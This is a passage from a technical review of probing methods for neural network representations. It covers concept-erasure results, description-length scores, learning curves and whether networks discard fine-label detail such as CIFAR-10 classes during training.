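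On BERT's representations of short biographies, this combination lowered the accuracy of MLP probes for gender from 99.4% to 54.1%. Always guessing the larger group would score 53.5%. But it kept only 50 dimensions, and accuracy at predicting occupation also fell, from 80.0% to 54.1%. Keeping 150 dimensions gave 55.9% for gender and 65.5% for occupation. On tweets with race labels based on dialect, LEOPARD without LEACE lowered accuracy from 88.0% to 56.8%, against a chance level of 50%.

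Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tested erasure with a tougher set of probes. For each edited representation, they trained three MLPs and seven Gaussian-kernel SVMs and reported the highest accuracy of the ten. With the best of the earlier methods they compared, this accuracy for gender or race was still 8 to 14 percentage points above chance, depending on the dataset and on whether BERT had been fine-tuned. The comparison did not include LEOPARD.

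The paper's own method, Obliviator, brought probe accuracy close to chance on all three datasets. It minimises the *Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion* (HSIC), which adds up squared covariances between smooth nonlinear functions of the representation and functions of the label. With suitable kernels, the HSIC is zero only if the representation and the label are independent. Obliviator reduces the HSIC over many rounds, and between rounds it rearranges the representation to make the remaining useful information easier to keep.

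Results for KRaM, an earlier nonlinear erasure method, suggest that measured accuracy depends on the choice of probe. Saillenfest and Lemberger measured 56.4% accuracy for gender after KRaM, only 2.9 points above chance. When Akbari and colleagues tested the same kind of BERT representations, accuracy stayed at least 8 points above chance after every earlier method, including KRaM. The two groups also used different implementations and data splits, so the probes may not explain the whole difference.

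### When strong probes fail for the wrong reason

Akbari and colleagues also found that their own MLP probes had missed information that was still present. In one experiment, they replaced Obliviator's many rounds with a single encoder that had four hidden layers. MLP probes for the erased attribute scored at chance on the encoder's output, but an SVM scored about 80%. They then reduced the number of dimensions with one of Obliviator's intermediate steps and trained the MLPs again, and the MLPs scored about as well as the SVM.

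The reduction is a fixed function of the representation, so by the data-processing inequality it cannot have added information about the attribute. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the first MLPs failed because they were difficult to train, not because the erasure had succeeded. On a probe curve, the same failure would make a nonlinear probe's score fall to chance.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, report a similar effect with MiMiC, an invertible edit that matches the averages and covariances of two classes. They applied it to a language model's representations of toxic and non-toxic prompts. New probes trained on the edited representations detected toxicity with 71.3% accuracy. After they undid the edit with its inverse, new probes scored 84.9%, close to the 86.8% on unedited representations. If the inverse treats every representation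 alike, it can only have made existing information easier to read.

The most complex probe is not always the most accurate. Simai and colleagues trained an encoder to make representations independent of a label, and a decoder to rebuild the original from the representation and the label. On tweets edited this way, a four-layer MLP predicted race with 52.9% accuracy, where chance was 50.1%. An SVM reached 56.0%, and a probe that copies the labels of the most similar training examples reached 57.3%.

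They also tested for independence without training a classifier. They used a *permutation test*, which measures the HSIC between representations and labels, then shuffles the labels many times to see how large a value chance alone produces. They ran it on 20 separate samples, at a threshold that would give about one false alarm in 20. The test detected dependence in none of the samples at 1,000 tweets per sample, in 4 at 2,000, and in 13 at 5,000. The edit had made race much harder to detect but had not erased it, and a study with only 1,000 examples would have missed the remaining dependence.

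### How large a gap counts as reformatting?

A strong probe's failure, like a weak one's, shows only that such probes can't read the property with the same data and tuning. The failure is stronger evidence of erasure if more data doesn't raise the score. A *positive control*, which tests the probe on representations known to contain the property, also helps. For example, a researcher could take an early checkpoint where the property is easy to read, scramble its representations with an invertible nonlinear map, and check that the probe can still find the property. A probe that fails this test can't be used to distinguish erasure from reformatting.

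When the nonlinear probe succeeds, its score limits how much training can have removed. Let L₁ and L₂ be the usable information that the linear probe extracts at its peak and at a later checkpoint, and let N₂ be what the nonlinear probe extracts at the later one, all in bits. At the peak, the representation contained at most H(Y) bits about the property. At the later checkpoint it still contains at least N₂, so training removed at most H(Y) − N₂. Any further fall in the linear score must come from the linear probe reading the remaining information less well:

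reformatted information ≥ (L₁ − L₂) − (H(Y) − N₂).

Rearranging the right-hand side gives

(N₂ − L₂) − (H(Y) − L₁).

The first bracket is the gap between the two probes at the later checkpoint, and the second is what the linear probe already missed when its accuracy peaked. Only the part of the gap that exceeds this earlier shortfall is proof of reformatting.

Suppose the property has an entropy of 1 bit and the linear probe's score falls from 0.90 to 0.50 bits. At the earlier checkpoint, the linear probe was 0.10 bits short of the entropy. If the nonlinear probe extracts 0.85 bits at the later checkpoint, the gap between the two probes is 0.35 bits, so at least 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25 of the 0.40 bits that the linear probe lost are due to reformatting. The other 0.15 could be reformatting or real loss. If the nonlinear probe extracts only 0.55 bits, the gap is 0.05 and the bound is negative,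 so either explanation could account for the whole fall.

A fixed number of percentage points cannot replace this calculation, because the same gap in accuracy can correspond to different amounts of information. The calculation assumes the linear probe is equally well trained at both checkpoints, and its result must exceed the variation between repeated fits and between test samples.

The nonlinear score should come from examples that weren't used to choose the probe. Reporting the best of ten test scores, as Akbari and colleagues do, is a sensible way to search for leaks, but it biases the score upwards. If ten independent probes guess at random on 1,000 balanced examples, the best will score about 52.4% on average.

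## What does description length show that accuracy hides?

A probe's accuracy does not show how many labelled examples the probe needed to reach it. Probes on two checkpoints can both reach 97% accuracy, one with a few hundred examples and the other only with a hundred thousand. If the model moved from the first checkpoint to the second during training, the property became much harder for a probe to learn but was not removed. Accuracy would stay flat for probes trained on a hundred thousand examples, but it would fall steeply for probes trained on a few hundred, which could look like erasure.

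*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes a score that accounts for this effort. The score, called *codelength*, is the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the representations. It includes the bits needed for labels that the probe predicts badly and, directly or indirectly, the bits needed to describe the probe.

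### Sending labels to someone who has the representations

Suppose Alice has a set of representations and their labels, and Bob has only the representations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If they share a trained probe, Alice can use its predictions to shorten the message. A label to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a label with a probability of 0.9 takes 0.15 bits and one with a probability of 0.1 takes 3.3. The total for n labels is

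L = −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ|zᵢ),

which is the probe's usual loss in bits, added up over the dataset. Without a probe, each label takes log₂ K bits, where K is the number of classes. The mutual information between label and representation limits how much any probe can save on average.

But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, and sending all its weights would take more bits than sending the labels without it. Voita and Titov's main probe has two hidden layers of 1,000 units and about 2 million weights. At 16 bits each, the weights would take 33 million bits, while the 950,000 part-of-speech labels take only about 5 million bits without a probe. Voita and Titov therefore use two methods that need fewer bits.

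### Paying for the weights directly

The *variational code* describes each weight only as precisely as the predictions require. Alice and Bob first agree on a prior, a probability distribution α over the possible weights. Alice then trains the probe and describes the result with a second distribution β, which is narrow for weights that need a specific value and broad for the others. The codelength is

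L_var = KL(β‖α) − E[Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ|zᵢ)],

where θ is the probe's weights and E is the average over weights drawn from β. The first term, a KL divergence, is the cost of the probe, and the second is the cost of the labels. Training minimises the sum, so the probe relies on a weight only if the weight saves more bits on the labels than it costs.

The two-number example shows how much the prior matters. Suppose Alice must send b for 800 inputs using a linear probe with two weights, and the prior for each weight is a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. If the representation is (a, b), the best code takes about 28 bits, with a weight of about 5 on b. If the representation is (a, 0.01b), the same predictions need a weight of about 520, which would take nearly 200,000 bits to send. The best code therefore hardly uses b and takes about 790 bits, compared with 800 without a probe.

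Under a prior that treats all scales alike, both representations would have the same codelength despite the shrinkage. *Pareto Probing* (2020) objects to the method because of this dependence on the prior, since a researcher can always choose one that favours certain probes.

### Sending the labels in blocks

The *online code*, also called the prequential code, never sends the weights. Alice and Bob agree in advance on the probe's design, its random starting weights and the training procedure. Alice sends a first block of labels at log₂ K bits each. Both of them train the probe on that block and get identical weights, so Alice can use the probe to encode the next block. They then train a new probe on everything sent so far, and continue in this way to the end. If the blocks end at labels t₁, t₂ and so on, the codelength is

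L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁),

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels. A probe that learns quickly shortens most of the message, while one that learns slowly helps only near the end. This code is easy to compute because it needs only ordinary probes, each trained on a larger share of the data than the last.

Take 800 balanced binary labels in blocks that end at 100, 200, 400 and 800. The first 100 labels cost 1 bit each. Suppose that, at the first checkpoint, the three probes have losses of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 bits per label on the blocks that follow. At the second checkpoint the losses are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, and at the third they are 0.95, 0.92 and 0.9. The number of bits for each block is then:

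| Checkpoint | Labels 1–100 | Labels 101–200 | Labels 201–400 | Labels 401–800 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 30 | 40 | 40 | 210 |
| Second | 100 | 90 | 120 | 40 | 350 |
| Third | 100 | 95 | 184 | 360 | 739 |

Between the first and second checkpoints, the codelength rises by two-thirds, although a probe trained on 400 labels does equally well at both. The property has become harder to learn but is still there. The last probe extracts 0.9 of the 1 bit per label, so training can have removed at most 0.1 bits. A researcher with only 100 training labels would have seen the loss rise from 0.3 to 0.9 bits and might have concluded that the network had discarded the property.

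At the third checkpoint, even the last probe saves only 0.1 bits per label. The other 0.9 bits may have been erased, or they may be in a form that this probe can't learn from 400 examples. But the codelength rules out strict erasure. Of the 2⁸⁰⁰ possible label sequences, at most 2⁷³⁹ can have a codelength of 739 bits or less, so if the labels were coin flips unrelated to the representations, the probability of a codelength this short would be at most 2⁻⁶¹.

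Voita and Titov estimate how much of an online code's length describes the probe by subtracting the loss of a probe trained on all the labels from the total length. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define a similar quantity for fine-tuning language models and measure the final model's loss on new examples. If the final losses in the example are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 bits per label, the excess description length is 130 bits at the first checkpoint, 270 at the second and 19 at the third.

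The third checkpoint has the smallest excess because its probes learned almost nothing. Donoway and colleagues likewise find that random labels give an excess near zero. So unless the final loss is also low, a small excess doesn't mean that a property is easy to learn.

*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) gives some theoretical support for treating the excess as the number of bits needed to describe a model. It proves that the excess can serve as an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights, measured relative to the weights that the training procedure tends to produce.

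### Real tags and random tags

Voita and Titov tested both codes on ELMo, an older language model. Their probes predicted either a word's real part of speech or the random tags of a control task. At layer 1, accuracy was 97.5% for real tags and 91.9% for random ones. But the codelengths for random tags were more than five times as long, at 470 kilobits versus 85 with the variational code and 515 versus 96 with the online code.

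At layer 0, which holds fixed word vectors, probes were more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the random tags took more bits to encode (267 kilobits, against 163 for the real ones). Having to memorise tags increases codelength but does not by itself lower accuracy.

The variational code also removes units that take more bits to describe than they save. At layer 1, the probe for real tags started with 1,000 units in each of its two layers and ended with 55 and 35. The probe for random tags ended with 272 and 260.

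For probe curves, the comparison between layers 1 and 2 may be more relevant, because their accuracies were close. They were 97.48% and 97.31% with one random seed for the probe, and 97.38% and 97.48% with another, so the ranking depended on the seed. Layer 1 had the shorter codelength with every seed, about 85 kilobits against 103 for layer 2. A codelength change of that size between two checkpoints would not show in the accuracy curve.

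Voita and Titov also report that codelength hardly depends on the probe's settings. They tried ten settings, with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. For real tags at layer 2, the online codelength ranged only from 107 to 116 kilobits, but for random tags at the same layer it ranged from 696 to 1,016 kilobits. The probe's settings therefore mattered much more when the tags were hard to read. A property also becomes harder to read when its probe accuracy falls, so a study of such a fall should still compare several probes.

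The two codes mostly agreed, which surprised Voita and Titov because Blier and Ollivier had found that variational codes were far longer than online ones for image classifiers. But the codes disagreed on coreference, the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, when Voita and Titov compared the trained ELMo with a version whose upper layers had random weights. For layer 2, the online code was shorter with the trained model (55 kilobits, versus 65 with the random one), while the variational code was slightly shorter with the random model (54.3 kilobits, versus 56.8 with the trained one). A small change in one codelength is therefore weak evidence unless the other changes in the same direction.

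### Codelength during training

In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) applied the variational code to the whole training history of a language model. They used MultiBERTs, a set of BERT models retrained from different random starting weights. The official checkpoints began at step 20,000, when many properties had already stabilised, so they trained and saved earlier ones themselves. This gave them 58 checkpoints from each of five training runs, or 290 models. They probed each model for nine tasks, from parts of speech to question answering, which took 2,610 probing runs.

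The paper measures performance by F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of the probe's answers for a class that are right with the share of that class's true cases it finds. Even probes on untrained models scored above 60 on parts of speech and coreference, probably because they memorised the random but fixed vectors of individual words. The paper therefore reports each codelength as a percentage of the codelength at step 0.

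F1 rose steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000. For part-of-speech tagging, it passed 90% of its final value around step 10,000 of 2 million, but the codelength kept shrinking. For coreference, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another, F1 improved little while the codelength continued to fall. The reported codelength combines the bits needed to describe the probe with the bits needed to encode the labels, so it doesn't show whether the probes became simpler or their predictions more confident.

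The paper reports no overall decline in F1 on any of the nine tasks, only slower growth until the end of training. Scores for individual parts of speech and kinds of name follow the same pattern, with those for nouns, people and organisations still improving after most others had levelled off. The study therefore shows that codelength can reveal an improvement that F1 does not, but it does not test whether codelength can explain a fall in F1.

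Two of the study's other measurements suggest how a less careful probe could have shown a fall in accuracy. The directions the probes used kept turning, by about 45 degrees between successive checkpoints during the steep phase and by 5 to 20 degrees at the end, so a frozen probe could have become less accurate while the refitted ones improved. The most useful layers also changed, moving lower for topic and higher for sentiment. The study's probes could follow this shift because they read a weighted sum of all layers.

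Müller-Eberstein and colleagues used only linear probes so that they could compare directions between tasks and checkpoints, and they acknowledge that these probes may miss more complex information. On question answering, the probes stayed mostly around the 50% baseline. Codelength measured with a linear probe misses the same information. For b in (a, ab), the probe needs about 1 bit per label however many labels Alice has already sent, exactly as it would if b were erased.

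Codelength does not always reveal more than accuracy. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, studied BERT models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Such models often learn to answer yes when the second sentence reuses words from the first. One training method designed to discourage this shortcut raised accuracy on examples where the shortcut fails from 38.9% to 74.0%. Yet word overlap became easier to read from the model's representations, and both measures showed a change of similar size. The online codelength for word overlap fell by about 35%, and a linear probe made 38% fewer errors as its accuracy rose from 88.8% to 93.0%.

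*The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (2021) found a case where codelength distinguished models less well than F1. It probed versions of CoVe, which takes its word representations from a machine translation model, for information about the phrases that make up a sentence. Versions with training losses from 1.9 to 2.5 had indistinguishable online codelengths, whereas F1 scores were indistinguishable only over a narrower range of losses.

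A score that keeps changing after accuracy levels off may also be measuring something other than the property. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) probed 37 early checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B for the difference between morally loaded and neutral sentences. Accuracy reached about 95% by step 4,000 and stayed there. Reblitz-Richardson then added noise to the activations until each probe's accuracy fell below 60%. The noise needed, averaged over layers, dropped from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000, which made the representation appear much more fragile.

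Most of that change came from the size of the activations. After Reblitz-Richardson rescaled each layer's activations to a standard size, the noise needed stayed nearly flat, at 13.8 and 15.0. Codelength can also depend on activation size, if the prior penalises large weights or the probe trains slowly on small activations. Repeating the measurement on rescaled activations would show how much of a change in codelength is due to scale.

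### How many labels should the probe get?

*Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) compares these scores by plotting a *learning curve*, which shows a probe's loss on new examples against the number of labels it was trained on. An ordinary probing study reports one point on the curve. With a flexible enough probe, the level the curve approaches as the number of labels grows gives the mutual information. The online codelength is roughly the area under the curve up to the size of the dataset. If two representations' curves cross, both the loss and the codelength can favour one representation on a small dataset and the other on a large one.

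Their example uses inputs made of many random bits. The label is the *parity* of a fixed but unknown subset of those bits, meaning whether the subset has an odd or even number of ones. One representation is the label with some errors, and the other is the raw input.

Suppose there are 100 bits and 10% of the noisy labels are wrong. With the noisy label, encoding the true label takes 0.47 bits per example, however many examples there are, because no probe can remove the errors. With the raw input, an ideal probe can solve a system of equations for the unknown subset. It needs 1 bit for each example that adds a new equation and none for the rest, so it needs at most 100 bits in total.

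Encoding the labels of 50 examples takes about 23 bits with the noisy label and about 50 with the raw input. For 1,000 examples, it takes about 469 bits with the noisy label and 100 with the raw input. The choice of probe matters just as much, because a linear probe could never learn the parity rule and would need about 1 bit per example however many examples there were.

Whitney and colleagues found such a reversal in ELMo's part-of-speech information. With 461 labels, the codelength for layer 1 was 14% longer than for layer 0, but with 474,838 labels, the codelength for layer 0 was 76% longer. Training could produce a similar reversal between two checkpoints, and whether the codelength rose or fell would then depend on how many labels the researcher used.

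They propose two scores that start from a target loss ε instead of a fixed number of labels. If L(n) is the expected loss of a probe trained on n labels, the *ε sample complexity* is the smallest n for which L(n) ≤ ε. The *surplus description length* is the area between the learning curve and the target:

SDL(ε) = Σ max(0, L(n) − ε),

where the sum runs over all n. Once the probe reaches the target, more data does not change either score, provided that more data never makes the probe worse.

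In the example with 800 labels, a target of 0.2 bits gives a sample complexity of 200 at the first checkpoint and 400 at the second, with surplus description lengths of 90 and 230 bits. The third checkpoint never reaches the target, so the researcher can report only a sample complexity above 400 and a surplus of at least 579 bits. These lower bounds show that the data was inconclusive, but not whether more data would help. If the property were erased, every larger dataset would produce a larger lower bound.

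With ELMo and a target loss of 0.1, the probe on layer 1 needed 237,967 labels and the probe on layer 2 needed 474,838, while the probe on layer 0 had not reached the target by then. Researchers have to choose the target, and Whitney and colleagues suggest using the loss of a large model trained on the raw inputs, which ensures that the target is attainable from the input. On a probe curve, the target should stay the same at every checkpoint. Whitney and colleagues acknowledge that both scores still depend on the probe and its training procedure, and suggest that future work could combine several procedures.

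The learning curve contains more information than any of these summaries. If a later checkpoint's curve reaches the same low loss as before but needs more labels, the property is still readable. If the curve levels off at a higher loss, the information may be gone or the probe may be unable to read it. For example, a linear probe for b levels off at 1 bit with (a, ab), even though b is fully present. It levels off at about 0.84 bits in the earlier example of 0.05b plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1, where no decoder could do better. A curve that is still falling at the largest dataset doesn't decide between these explanations.

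Summaries of the curve also differ in how they weight small datasets. When the blocks of an online code double in size, the last block contains half the labels, so the total code length can hide large differences among probes trained on few examples. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), which tests features extracted from language models, trains probes on 1 to 256 labelled documents per class. It averages their accuracy over a logarithmic scale, so every doubling of the number of labels counts equally.

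*Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (Mutlu, 2026) provides recent evidence that the number of labels matters. Mutlu trained 20 pairs of small image networks on handwritten digits. The two networks in each pair started with the same weights, but one learned the digits 0 to 4 first and the other learned 5 to 9 first. After learning the remaining digits, both trained on identical data for another 10,000 steps. Their final accuracies were about 0.25 points apart on average, but their representations still differed, as measured by centred kernel alignment.

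Mutlu then fitted new linear probes to the last hidden layer of each network. With 25 labelled images per digit, probes were 1.0 percentage point more accurate on the networks that had learned 0 to 4 first. The difference shrank to 0.58 points with 50 images per digit, 0.29 with 100 and 0.09 with 500. At 500, a statistical test supported the conclusion that the two groups differed by less than half a point.

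These differences are small, and only the one at 50 images per digit was statistically clear by itself. It remained when Mutlu refitted the probes from five different starting points. Mutlu compared separate networks rather than successive checkpoints, but the same measurement would work along a single training run. The results at 50 images per digit alone would have suggested that one group of networks held slightly less information about the digits, but with 500 images per digit, linear probes could read that information almost equally well from both groups.

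## What happens to details that the training task does not reward?

A network that only has to sort photographs into animals and vehicles can ignore the difference between cats and dogs. If probes find that difference early in training but not later, the network may have discarded a detail that did not improve its performance. Researchers test this by training a network on *coarse* labels, each covering several original classes, and then checking whether a decoder can recover the original, *fine* labels. The coarse label alone narrows down the possible fine labels. If it covers five equally common classes, guessing among them is correct 20% of the time, so only decoder accuracy above 20% shows that finer detail survived.

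### A network that lost the ten classes

Kleinman and colleagues ran this experiment on CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. They split the classes into even-numbered and odd-numbered groups, an arbitrary division that puts aeroplanes with frogs and cars with cats, and trained a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, to predict which group a photograph belonged to. The group carries 1 bit of information, and the class carries log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. To measure usable information, they fitted a decoder with two hidden layers to the 512 activations of the network's last layer.

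Usable information about the group rose towards 1 bit. Usable information about the class also rose, although the training labels did not include the class. Around epoch 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the class information fell until the decoder could extract only the part that follows from knowing the group. The other 2.32 bits, which distinguish the five classes within a group, were no longer usable. Accuracy on new images kept improving in the meantime.

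The fall appeared when the network trained on batches of 128 images or fewer, but not with larger batches. It also appeared when the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, started at 0.05 or more. With a starting rate of 0.01, the class information rose and did not fall. That network still reached 95.8% accuracy on the coarse task, compared with 96.8% for a starting rate of 0.05, so a network could do the task well without losing the class information.

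The learning rate did not have to be high when the network forgot the information, either. The rate shrank by 3% after every epoch, so a run that started at 0.1 was down to about 0.005 by epoch 100, which is lower than the starting rate at which the network kept the information. The large steps earlier in the run must have mattered.

The result was weaker in other networks and datasets. In All-CNN, a network made only of convolutional layers, the class information rose and fell but stayed somewhat above the minimum. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes in 20 natural groups such as aquatic mammals, a ResNet-18 ended with little more than the group information, but with no visible rise and fall during training. Kleinman and colleagues suggest that the settings may have been unsuitable, that 500 images per class may be too few, or that similar classes offer little extra detail to learn. They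 also note that the total could stay flat while the network learns some details and loses others.

They then made class information rise and fall on CIFAR-100 by training on the 100 classes for 20 epochs before switching to the 20 groups. Final accuracy on the groups was 85.6%, compared with 83.5% without this pretraining. But the class information fell after the researchers stopped rewarding it, which is different from a network picking up and dropping a detail by itself.

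In the checkerboard task used by Kleinman and colleagues, the last layer needs only the direction of the correct target, not the checkerboard's colour. In versions with 10 and 20 colours, networks with random starting weights could solve the task with almost no usable colour information in the last layer at any point in training, so that layer had almost none to lose. When Kleinman and colleagues first trained the networks to name the colour for 20 epochs, some colour information remained at the end of training on direction. In the two-colour version, the activations for red and green checkerboards merged for only one of the two correct directions. Longer pretraining left more colour information and lowered accuracy on new examples, the opposite of its effect on CIFAR-100.

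### Collapsed classes that still contain the fine labels

*Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (Yang, Steinhardt and Hu, 2023) reports nearly the opposite result with the same kind of network. The researchers merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs, such as aeroplanes with dogs and cats with ships, and trained a ResNet-18 until it reached *neural collapse*, which Papyan and colleagues described in 2020. In neural collapse, as training continues after the network classifies every training image correctly, the last-layer representations of each class contract towards their average, and the class averages move to equal distances from one another.

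The usual measure of the contraction is

NC₁ = (1/C) Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†),

where C is the number of classes. The matrix Σ_W is the covariance of the representations around their own class average, and Σ_B is the covariance of the class averages around the overall average. Tr adds up the diagonal entries of the product. The symbol † marks the pseudo-inverse, which acts as an inverse in the directions where the class averages differ and gives zero in all other directions. NC₁ approaches zero as the classes collapse.

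NC₁ can be low even when the detail within a class is still large, because it only measures variation within a class along directions in which the class averages differ. If a is the training label in the representation (a, b) from the earlier examples, the class averages differ only along a, and all the variation within a class lies along b. NC₁ is then exactly zero, although b is present at full strength. With five merged classes, the averages differ in at most four directions, so NC₁ does not measure such variation in at least 508 of the 512 dimensions of a ResNet-18's last layer.

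Collapse is often incomplete even by such measures. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) notes that for handwritten digits, the variance within classes is about a ten-thousandth of the variance between classes. For a reduced version of ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, the variance within classes is greater than the variance between them.

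Yang and colleagues confirmed that NC₁ fell towards zero for their five merged classes. They also measured the average squared distance between images for every pair of original classes, which includes all directions. Images of the same original class moved closer together early in training, and the two classes in each merged pair moved closer together later. At the end, distances within a merged class were small, but images were still closer to others of their own original class than to images of the class it was merged with.

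To find out how much of the original labelling survived, they mapped the training images' representations to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method designed to keep near neighbours together, and split each merged class into two clusters. They then trained a linear probe to predict these clusters from the original representations and tested it on new images. The probe identified the original class with over 93% accuracy, compared with the 50% expected from knowing only the merged class. A ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels did about as well.

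The clusters don't come with class labels, so Yang and colleagues tried every way of matching them to classes and reported the best result. With two clusters in each of five pairs, choosing the best match can add very little to the score. The probe was also trained without fine labels, so it can't have learned the distinction from them. The two original classes must have been the most prominent division within each merged class. This division was still visible in the distances and the t-SNE plots after 1,000 epochs.

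Like ResNet, the image network DenseNet kept the original classes apart, but VGG merged them even early in training. ResNet and DenseNet have shortcut connections that carry activations past some layers, and VGG does not. Shortcuts are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because All-CNN also lacks them and still held some of the class information in Kleinman and colleagues' experiment. Yang and colleagues do not settle on a cause.

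Similarity between the merged classes also mattered. On CIFAR-100's natural groups, a ResNet-18 mixed bicycles with motorcycles but kept both apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains. It also mixed crabs with lobsters. When Yang and colleagues merged the 100 classes at random instead, the original classes within each group were much easier to tell apart. This fits Kleinman and colleagues' near-minimal result on the natural groups but does not explain the disagreement on CIFAR-10, where both teams merged classes without regard to similarity.

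### Did the ten classes disappear or only shrink?

On CIFAR-10, both teams report results for a ResNet-18 with a starting learning rate of 0.1 and the same weight decay, a rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The experiments differ in most other respects:

| | Kleinman and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training labels | 2 groups of 5 classes | 5 groups of 2 classes |
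| Accuracy from the group alone | 20% | 50% |
| Learning-rate schedule | Falls by 3% per epoch | A standard decay schedule |
| Decoder | Nonlinear network trained on fine labels | Clustering, then a linear probe |
| Examples for the decoder | 7,500 | The training set |
| Rescaling of activations | None reported | None reported for the probe; t-SNE adapts to local distances |
| Metric | Usable information | Accuracy |
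| Fine labels at the end | About 1 of 3.32 bits | Over 93% correct |

Fano's inequality, which limits how much uncertainty a given error rate can leave, puts the two results on a common scale. An error rate of 7% over ten classes leaves at most 0.59 bits of uncertainty about the class. The representations in Yang and colleagues' network therefore contain at least 2.73 bits about the original class, which is 0.41 bits more than the merged label supplies. This is a bound on mutual information, and the usable information could be lower.

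The class differences may also have survived in Kleinman and colleagues' network but become too small for their decoder to use. Such shrinkage, as in (a, 0.01b), lies between erasure and re-encoding. The detail stays in the same place and form, but the smaller it becomes, the less noise is needed to hide it.

A bound from *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* makes this precise. Scale the representations so that the longest has length 1, and let V be the average variance within a class. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is then added to each activation, the information about the input beyond what the training label supplies is at most

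V / (2σ²)

in natural units, each worth 1.44 bits. For (a, 0.01b) with a as the label, V is about 0.0001. At a noise level of 0.1, the bound is 0.007 bits, so training has practically erased b. At a noise level of 0.001, the bound is about 72 bits and rules out nothing, and a decoder can in fact read b almost perfectly.

Measuring bits instead of accuracy could hide a shrunken detail even without noise, because a probe with limited weights extracts few bits about b from (a, 0.01b) even when all its answers are right. Kleinman and colleagues trained their decoder with a penalty on large weights. They also used dropout, which can hide small class differences behind random fluctuations in the much larger group signal. Yang and colleagues looked for clusters inside each merged class, where the differences between groups do not interfere.

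Weight decay could explain the shrinkage. With Kleinman and colleagues' settings, a weight that does not affect the loss would shrink to about 0.15% of its original size over a long run that starts at a learning rate of 0.1. If the run started at 0.01, the weight would keep about 52%. If it started at 0.1 but used batches of 512 instead of 128, each epoch would have a quarter as many steps, and the weight would keep about 20%. These differences match the pattern of forgetting, which Kleinman and colleagues attribute to the regularising effect of small batches and large steps. They kept weight decay fixed when they varied the batch size and learning rate, so their results do not distinguish between the two explanations.

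There is also evidence that shrinkage is not the full explanation. Yang and colleagues' final probe was an ordinary linear classifier on the original activations, so the class differences in their network were large enough for a simple decoder to detect. For shrinkage to be the full explanation, the differences in Kleinman and colleagues' network would have to be even smaller, or their decoder less sensitive. The variance within each group would help to test this, but Kleinman and colleagues do not report it. The different labels or learning-rate schedules could also have led one network to lose information that the other kept.

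The closest related experiment shows only that small features are easy to overlook. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained a network to report an easy feature, the value of one input, and a hard one, whether an odd number of four other inputs were on. The network reported both perfectly, but the hard feature accounted for far less of the variation in its activations. When they kept only the two directions with the most variation, accuracy on the easy feature stayed perfect, but accuracy on the hard one fell to chance and stayed there until they kept at least four. New classifiers, linear or nonlinear, also relied more on the easy feature when both features predicted a new label equally well and with high accuracy. The original task rewarded both features, so the experiment does not show what happens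 to a detail that training ignores.

The shrinkage hypothesis therefore remains untested for Kleinman and colleagues' network. One could test it directly by taking their checkpoints from after epoch 100, subtracting each group's average representation, rescaling the remaining variation to a standard size in every direction and refitting the decoder. If the decoder could then recover the ten classes, the differences between them had only shrunk. If it failed again, that would be stronger evidence that the information was lost, though the decoder could still miss information stored in a complex nonlinear format. Running the same decoder on Yang and colleagues' network would show whether it can detect class differences of the size found there.

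### Details that are readable before training

A network can lose a detail without having learned it first. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) made images of objects that varied independently in shape, texture and colour. They trained two image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to classify one of these features and fitted linear decoders for all three. Each decoder chose among seven values, so chance accuracy was 14.3%.

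Before any training, all three features were readable above chance, and colour was perfectly readable from AlexNet's last convolutional layer. Training on one feature made that feature easier to read, unless it was already at the maximum. The other two became harder to read than in the untrained network but stayed above 14.3%. Hermann and Lampinen chose each decoder from 36 combinations of learning rate and weight decay, some with no weight decay, so a penalty on large weights is less likely to have caused the drop.

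This experiment compared trained networks with untrained ones. In another, Hermann and Lampinen followed a network during training. The inputs were lists of 32 bits, and the label agreed with an easy feature 65% of the time and with a hard one 90% of the time. At the start, a probe could read the easy feature with about 75% accuracy. Its accuracy jumped early in training, then declined as the network learned the hard feature, but stayed above chance. The easy feature helped predict the label, so probe accuracy can also fall for a useful detail once the network finds a better one.

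When the easy feature predicted the label well, the network largely ignored the hard one, and decoders could barely read it. Nonlinear decoders trained on 2,048 examples did only slightly better than linear ones. Yet decoders could still read individual bits from the part of the input that defines the hard feature with about 80% accuracy. The hard feature depends on whether two bits differ, so a decoder that recovered each bit with 80% accuracy and independent errors would get the feature right only 68% of the time. A moderate loss of information about the bits can therefore look like a much larger loss of information about the feature.

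### When the loss penalises or rewards the detail

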